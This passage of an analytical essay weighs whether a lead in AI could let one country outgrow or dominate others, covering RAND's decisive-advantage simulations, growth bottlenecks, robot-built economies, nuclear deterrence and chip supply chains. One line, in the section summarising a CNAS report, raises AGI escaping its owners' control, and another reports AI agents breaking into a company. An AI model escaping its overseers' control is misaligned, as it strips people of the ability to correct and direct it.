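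Countries also trade, and a group that trades freely grows like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country had the same AI, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks America might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70 percent. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73 percent. America and its allies together already have more than half.

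A bloc of that size could stop trading with the others and still outgrow them. Ending trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines output falling by two-thirds everywhere at first. He thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would recover quickly.

Davidson considers copying a much more serious obstacle. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI would earn the most by directing them. An American company might sell its AI to a German manufacturer, which would use it to build better robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. American companies would compete fiercely for such customers, and if the US government banned the sales, some of the business might go to Chinese companies.

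The leader therefore cannot ignore market share while trying to outgrow other countries. If it sells its AI widely, it gains customers and income, but its customers' economies grow too. If it holds its AI back, it might outgrow them, but it leaves the foreign market to its rival in the meantime. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely route is for America and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. America would then have a strong reason to care whose AI its allies used.

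A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects less copying, because no human researchers would be left to leak secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. Having no human researchers would address leaks through spies and former employees, but not copying by customers. Davidson doubts that any country could stop others from getting hold of its robots and taking them apart.

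A lead in output might also be temporary, because the leader's growth would slow as technology approached its limits and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of those resources.

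### A hundredfold gap

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI would become a decisive economic advantage. Such an advantage keeps widening because AI capability, its use across the economy and investment reinforce one another. The leader need not intend to dominate anyone, and a large enough shock could still end its advantage.

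Such a gap might widen slowly, so Sytsma also counts how often the leader becomes 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire output.

To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years from an equal start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower (1.26^20 ≈ 100). If the follower grew by 3 percent a year, the leader would have to grow by almost 30 percent. No large economy has ever grown that fast. A comment on the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives two of the fastest build-ups on record. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by 13 percent a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. A country that grew 14 points faster than its rival for 20 years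 would end up about 14 times as rich.

Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts the income gap between Britain and Mali at about fivefold in 1800 and about 25-fold today. Sytsma's threshold is four times as large and must be reached within two decades. In an earlier RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) found growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 only when AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. An economy that used AI mainly to assist its researchers fell far short of that advantage.

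A smaller gap might still matter a great deal. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year technological advantage. Sytsma's gap is also in income per person, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If Americans were 100 times as rich as the Chinese, the American economy would be only about 25 times as large as China's.

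### The RAND model

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap in how much work that AI does, and the hardware gap in how much physical equipment they have for running it.

Let x, z and h stand for the leader's advantage in technology, deployment and hardware, and y for its advantage in income. All four are logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

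- *Technology*: change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- *Deployment*: change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- *Hardware*: change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The three λs describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests, and at −0.14 it halves every five years. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

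The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI has more uses (ρ). A leader that wants to use more AI than its hardware can run has to slow down (τ), but it can spend its extra income on more hardware (μ).

If investors respond quickly, the income gap is x + z. A leader whose AI is twice as good and which uses twice as much AI-augmented labour is then four times as rich. If investment is slow, the leader is only about 2.6 times as rich at first, because income also depends on machines and buildings it has not built yet.

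### When use and learning feed each other

Suppose the head start is over, investors respond quickly, and there is plenty of hardware. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the gaps still widen whenever

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the *development flywheel*, a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

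In his example of a flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81, which is larger than the product of the λs, 0.04, so the gaps widen even though the follower copies quickly. In his example of a scaling wall, where AI stops improving much, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The product of β and ρ is now 0.005, which is smaller than the product of the λs, 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

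The flywheel slows down once the leader runs short of hardware. What matters then is how quickly income buys more of it, and the condition becomes βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λ₃ is −0.2, so 0.09 is greater than 0.02 and the gaps still widen. But they now take about four and a half years to double instead of one. (Since the gaps are logarithms, doubling one turns an advantage of two times into four, and four into 16.)

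A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the follower earns less and cannot build as fast. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion and which customers could help pay for. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he points out that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models.

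### The simulations

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about 21 percent of the runs. In about 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

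A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap widened, but it made large gaps more common. When investment was fast, 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62 percent of runs with a two-year head start. Slow investment delayed large gaps but usually didn't prevent them.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the flywheel for two, since a flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage before the gap gets that large. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. A few runs with an explosion got there in about three years.

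### Taking away the leader's foreign customers

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was already five times as rich. One of them, *ecosystem containment*, is closely related to market share. The follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers. *Full-stack denial* goes much further and restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supplies and infrastructure. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

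| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| Full denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

This seems at first to support the argument that market share is irrelevant. In an intelligence explosion, losing customers in third countries almost never stops the leader. Without one, it sometimes does, though the 14.5 percent figure represents only about a dozen runs.

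But the model contains no third countries, and Sytsma had to guess how losing them would affect the leader. Medium containment reduces β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and makes λ₂ slightly more negative. In the flywheel example, βρ falls from 0.81 to 0.58, still far above the 0.044 needed for the gaps to widen. When hardware is short, as it was in nearly all the runs without an explosion, the condition for widening gaps no longer depends on ρ or λ₂, so containment works mainly through the 10 percent cut in β.

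Containment also leaves μ, the link from income to hardware, unchanged. A real leader that lost its foreign customers would lose revenue and have less to spend on data centres, so the low figures for containment are weak evidence about what those customers are worth. The figures also don't cover market share before the gap opens, because Sytsma's policies begin when the leader is already five times as rich. In his explosion runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough, about twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap.

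### How much the assumptions decide

The headline result, that about half the runs produce a 100-fold gap, depends mainly on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. He draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, he assumes an intelligence explosion in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. A positive λ₁ always widens the gaps in this model, so the follower could catch up only in the other 1,500 or so runs, and it did in more than half of those.

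About 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would also give a 100-fold gap about a 20 percent chance. The simulations are therefore much better evidence about what follows from an intelligence explosion than about how likely economic dominance is. Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts.

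The top of the range is questionable too. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed. This gives 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5. But the calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, while λ₁ should measure how much that speed rises as the gap grows. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

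The equations let a gap grow forever. If λ₁ is 0.5 and the leader's technology starts twice as good, it will be more than 10⁴⁴ times as good after ten years, which is impossible. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying got easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. It might settle below 100-fold in some of his runs.

He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. The model leaves out alliances and trade in goods and services. On Davidson's argument, trade could matter a great deal, since a leader that exports its AI also speeds up its customers' growth.

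### Work that stays slow

Many economists doubt that even excellent AI would produce growth of 26 percent a year, because output depends on the slowest parts of production. For example, a product might require ten equally important tasks, with total output equal to the harmonic mean of the ten. If AI made nine of them infinitely productive and the tenth stayed as it was, output would rise only tenfold. A leader in that position could not become 100 times as rich as a country without AI.

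Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the slow tasks *weak links*. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if people had kept doing by hand every task they did by hand in 1950. Better machines raised productivity mostly by taking over more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These projections rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement the two economists themselves call heroic.

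Several kinds of physical work could be weak links. According to the figures Sytsma uses, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 15 months to 5.5 years. Power stations and transmission lines also take years. Experiments can be slow too, since a plant breeder gets only one or two harvests a year however good the software is. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people would still have to decide which hypotheses to test.

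Whether the last weak links disappear depends on the assumptions made about them. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a single essential physical task that machines cannot do at any price would keep human labour a bottleneck, even with unlimited computing power. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data and eventually take over all of them. But this could take a very long time, and a leader needs the gap to open before its rival catches up.

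Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks most of the disagreement about growth comes from how seriously people take these bottlenecks. The optimists mainly expect them to disappear sooner. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent, compared with the 13 percent that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches by 2040.

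### Robots that build robots

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI could build its own workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that robots do all the work and that the economy puts its output into building more machines, power stations and robots. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but to less than two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every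 20 months.

He answers several of the objections. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Research might get harder, but he doesn't assume any new research in his calculation. He also points out that workers freed from other tasks could do the tasks that machines cannot. In the ten-task example, if everyone moved to the tenth task, ten times as much of it would get done and the limit on output would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

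This makes a permanent physical limit on growth look unlikely, provided AI can run all the machines. It gives less support to the idea that growth would be fast from the start. Binder himself expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because there are few robots today and few machines that can build them. He thinks electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. The first doubling would be only a little faster than China's growth between 2004 and 2007, while the second would be far faster than any on record.

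The next table shows how long a leader would take to outgrow a rival whose economy grows 2 percent a year, if the leader sustained each growth rate. Binder's figure is for physical output and the others are for income.

| Leader's growth per year | Based on | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Jones and Tonetti's slow case in 2075 | 470 years | 940 years |
| 13% | Their fastest case in 2040 | 22 years | 45 years |
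| 30% | Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 | 9 years | 19 years |
| 100% | Binder's automated economy | 3 years | 7 years |

All these figures assume that the rival never gets the technology. If it gets the same technology later and grows just as fast, the gap stops widening at that point. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rival's production. By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead, about what the United States has had over China in recent years, would give the leader only 1.5 times as much as its rival. A 100-fold gap would require a head start of more than six and a half years.

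The gap could grow beyond that if growth kept accelerating, as Davidson expects, or if the leader stopped its rival from automating. Otherwise the rival would have an enormous industrial economy, only somewhat smaller than the leader's. It could go on making chips and running data centres for customers abroad, and its existing customers would still be worth keeping.

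## From capability to military and political power

A country that loses the economic race can keep its foreign customers unless someone forces it to give them up. The other half of premise 3 is that the leader could do this, because better AI would give it military and political power over every rival.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape its owners' control or upset politics at home and abroad, either of which could weaken the country that built it first.

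CNAS concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find tasks at which AGI was both useful and cheaper than the alternatives, and it might sometimes find none. An air force with more pilots than working aircraft, for example, gains little from an AI that flies as well as a person. But CNAS is writing about AI at roughly human level. People who expect one country to dominate usually have superintelligence in mind, which might do things that no number of human-level systems could.

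### Drones, plans and persuasion

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces, and new weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as today's. He also expects robot factories to build billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also describes AI that could out-think human commanders in battle and politicians.

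The drones depend on factories as well as intelligence. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines the contest between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better aircraft. The result comes from a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Frederick Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Under that law, 100 aircraft would each have to be about 90 times as good as a drone to match 950 drones.

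The square law assumes that every drone can attack any aircraft, so it overstates the swarm's strength. Even so, a country with slightly worse AI and many more factories could win such a battle. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so its market share gives it an industry it could turn to military use.

Persuasion depends on reach. A leader's AI might be able to talk foreign voters into almost anything, but if those voters all used a rival's assistants, it would first have to get their attention. The ability might also spread beyond the leader. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries less about one country dominating the others than about small groups using AGI for mass subversion or to build weapons of mass destruction.

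### The evidence on hacking

The evidence is better for cyber operations than for the other mechanisms, because testers can measure hacking ability without a real conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best models could carry out most of a long attack on a simulated network by themselves, and that this ability was growing faster than earlier trends had suggested. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

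Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that gets past any cyber defence and disables an enemy's command systems. Tests so far have not shown anything close to that. An army has many separate networks, and some of its equipment is not networked. Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, as the makers of Firefox did with Claude Mythos Preview. A secret way into an enemy's network is of little use once the enemy finds and closes it, so the leader in AI would have to open many at once and use them almost immediately.

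### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in dust storms. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

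For that to be true, AI would have to speed up military research a great deal. A leader that starts L years before its rival and works s times as fast as people do now completes s × L years of ordinary research before the rival starts. With a seven-month lead, about the recent American average, the leader would have to work 34 to 51 times as fast to gain 20 to 30 years of research. At ten times the present speed, or a century of progress in a decade, the same lead would yield about six years of research.

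The war is also weaker evidence about technology than the casualty figures suggest. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the new weapons did so much damage partly because poorly trained Iraqi troops made mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The coalition's crews had trained for years on equipment like the M1 tank, which entered service in 1980. Despite his defeat, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

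### What nuclear weapons change

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a rival that has them can refuse to be dominated if it has a *second-strike capability*, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could take this ability away. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They think removing a second-strike capability would be extremely difficult, though a very fast takeoff might change their answer.

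Winter-Levy explains that when both sides have secure nuclear forces, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to take the greater risk. A nuclear power can still lose many disputes, but an opponent that threatens its territory or its government risks a nuclear war. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet it cannot dictate to Russia on matters Russia cares enough about.

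North Korea is a more extreme case. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, yet they have had very little success in making it do what they want. Even the 100-fold gap in income per person that Sytsma looked for would give the United States a far smaller advantage over China than these two countries have over North Korea. Both its nuclear weapons and China's protection have helped North Korea hold out.

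To remove this limit, a leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles that survived, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or do all three.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and from satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and the rival can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile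 submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 more years.

Faster science could make that forecast too optimistic. In a scenario from SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines has been on its first deployment, navies have sensors that nobody expected before the end of the century. The US Navy had a temporary advantage in tracking submarines for part of the Cold War, because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could never find all of them at once.

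Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI is well suited to searching for these trucks, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An attacker would then bombard the whole area where a truck might be. If the attacker last saw the truck 30 minutes before its warheads arrived, and the truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, that area is about 2,800 square kilometres. If the delay is only ten minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres.

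The defender can respond cheaply. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Lalwani also suggests hanging netting over roads and building decoy trucks. None of this requires the world's best AI. Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to help the side that is hiding, too. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI could make deception so effective that it works as a "fog of war machine".

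### Stopping the missiles or the order to launch them

A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and reaches its target in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can send decoys with their warheads, and a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor.

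Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. More than half of those weapons were slow drones, which are easier to intercept than ballistic missiles. Even a 99 percent interception rate would let through three of 300 missiles, which is tolerable if they carry conventional explosives but catastrophic if they carry nuclear warheads.

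With enough factories, a country might overcome the cost problem. But its rival would see the interceptors being deployed and could look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that no missile shield would stop. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's ports.

An attacker who targets the command system does not need to find every weapon. A country's leaders need radars, satellites and radio links to learn of an attack and order a reply. An attacker could try to hack these systems, and hacking is the area where AI has made the most visible progress. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the most uncertain. The attacker would probably need lasting access to the enemy's network, and an enemy that discovered the intrusion could take it for the start of a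 nuclear war. The attacker could rehearse only on a model of the network, built from what its spies had learned.

Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain has been destroyed, and it may order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically. Hacking might therefore delay a second strike without preventing it, though a delay could give the attacker time to destroy more weapons.

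### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads. An attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 15, each of which could destroy much of a city. If p is the chance of destroying any one warhead, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
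| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

In reality the attempts are not independent, because one submarine carries many warheads. If the rival's 300 warheads were split evenly among six submarines, and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the attacker would have a 74 percent chance of sinking all six and a 26 percent chance of leaving at least one afloat with 50 warheads on board.

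Missile defence improves the attacker's chances. If it stopped 95 percent of the warheads that survived the first strike, on average fewer than one would land, and there would be a 47 percent chance that none did. With 99 percent success at both stages, the chance that none land rises to 97 percent. The leader does not need perfection at either stage, which is the best reason to take Aschenbrenner's claim seriously. But these figures assume that the two stages fail independently, and a single misunderstanding, for example about the rival's decoys, could make both fail.

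Experts also disagree about whether partial success is worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academic deterrence theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader that could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 warheads might make more convincing threats, and the rival might give way in some disputes, but it is much less likely to give up its independence.

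The attacker would also have to trust these percentages without testing the whole plan. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. A president can imagine a failed nuclear attack more easily than life after losing an AI race.

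Fearon concludes that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible, so even a country with enormous economic and military advantages could not safely invade another nuclear-armed major power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large enough lead in AI could make a reliable disarming strike possible. Fearon's case is the stronger of the two if the rival keeps adapting, but it is weaker if the rival doesn't notice the danger in time.

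Adapting has its own dangers, because faster trucks have more accidents and a government that fears for its command system might let junior officers launch weapons. Horowitz (2026) thinks nuclear powers are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could strike back. A leader that threatened its rival's nuclear forces without being able to destroy them might become less safe.

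### A rival with slightly weaker AI

Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive military advantage are a very rapid leap in capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrents. They take both from people who favour a race, and do not argue that either will be met. They also apply them only to superintelligence. With AGI, they write, a country might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by developing it first.

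Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leap in AI capability would be large enough for the leader to defeat its rivals. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level of AI that dominates every lower level, even the one just below it. But if AI improves in many small steps, a leader that could easily defeat a country with today's AI might not defeat one just a step behind. In their example, the leader has level 30 AI and its rival has level 29.

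Whether the leader in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent depends partly on how fast AI capability grows. The leader's AI has to find every submarine, while the follower's AI only has to help a few of them hide. It can do this by designing better decoys, searching command networks for weaknesses and suggesting new patrol routes. If the follower is seven months behind and capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is a little over twice as good, which is unlikely to be enough to find every submarine. If capability doubles every month, the same seven-month lag makes the leader's AI 128 times as good, and nobody knows whether good hiding would still work.

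### How quickly armed forces change

A better design is no use in a war until factories have built the weapon and soldiers have learned to use it. The United States signed the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Organising forces can take as long as equipping them. In 1940 France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had learned to concentrate its own in fast armoured divisions linked by radio, and it defeated France in six weeks. Heitzenrater and colleagues think that the American military may have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

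Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance. Automated factories might shorten the delay, and superintelligent planners might reduce the time needed for training. But generals and politicians would still have to approve the plans, and they would probably want more tests than usual before risking the country's security on them.

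Software can change much faster than hardware. An intelligence agency could use a new model to analyse satellite images and sonar recordings it already had, with no new equipment for the rival to see. Winter-Levy thinks the main question is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. He considers such hidden improvements more likely to open a temporary window of advantage than a huge programme of sensors and interceptors. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible if takeoff is very fast and the leader can disarm its rival mainly with weapons and sensors it already has. If the leader needs millions of new interceptors, the rival will probably have years to respond.

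### Power over other countries

Military superiority does not always produce obedience. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Between 1945 and 1949, it did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. Perry World House expects that even wonder weapons would not remove all the obstacles to turning military strength into political results, and might make some worse.

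Even assuming that AGI exists or is imminent, CNAS still wants Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian countries' digital infrastructure and to offer other governments AI that suits democracies. It evidently does not expect AGI to achieve these aims by itself.

Political pressure can remove a company's installed base even if the country applying it has no decisive advantage. In 2020, after American sanctions and lobbying, the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A leader with much better AI might persuade more countries to do the same, and sooner, because it could offer better replacements and make more frightening threats.

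China's nuclear weapons would not protect those sales. China could credibly threaten nuclear war if its survival were at stake, but not to stop one of its companies from losing a telephone contract in Brazil. A secure nuclear force could therefore protect China's government, territory and home market from a much more capable America while Chinese companies lost most of their customers abroad.

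## What a leading AI power needs from allies and foreign suppliers

The United States cannot make an advanced AI chip by itself, because many of the machines, factories and materials it needs are in other countries. Anthropic credits America's lead in compute partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Premise 4 holds only if none of these suppliers can stop the leader by refusing to deliver. That depends on which suppliers refused, how long the takeoff lasted and what the US government could do in response.

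### From design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software, most of which comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The company then sends the design to a factory, which uses light to print it on a silicon wafer, layer by layer.

Printing the finest layers of a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny drops of tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin gives off EUV light, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss focus it on the wafer. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to develop EUV machines and failed. The Chinese company SiCarrier is reportedly trying now. Chipmakers print coarser layers with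 older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML dominates that market too, although Chinese firms have begun to make simple DUV machines.

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. The first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that it made in Arizona, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

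The memory is a special kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of chips that feeds data to the processor very quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 percent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest.

Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a machine print on a wafer. Ajinomoto, also Japanese, makes nearly all of one insulating film used in the packages of high-end processors. Japan has used this position once, in 2019, when it restricted exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chip production continued because companies used their stocks, found other sources and started making some of the materials at home. Japan restored normal trade in 2023.

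China controls many of the raw materials. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to Rhodium Group. It makes about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the optical fibre that connects chips in a data centre. It also makes almost all raw gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics, and most of the strong magnets used in the motors of chipmaking machines.

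The finished chips need electricity. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, and only a few companies in America, Germany and Japan make the largest gas turbines. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough spare electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice what it projects for the United States. Huawei's systems use 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so if China used them, it would get only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia data centres provide. American companies that cannot get enough power at home can build abroad. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that they want to expand to five gigawatts.

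### Stock and flow

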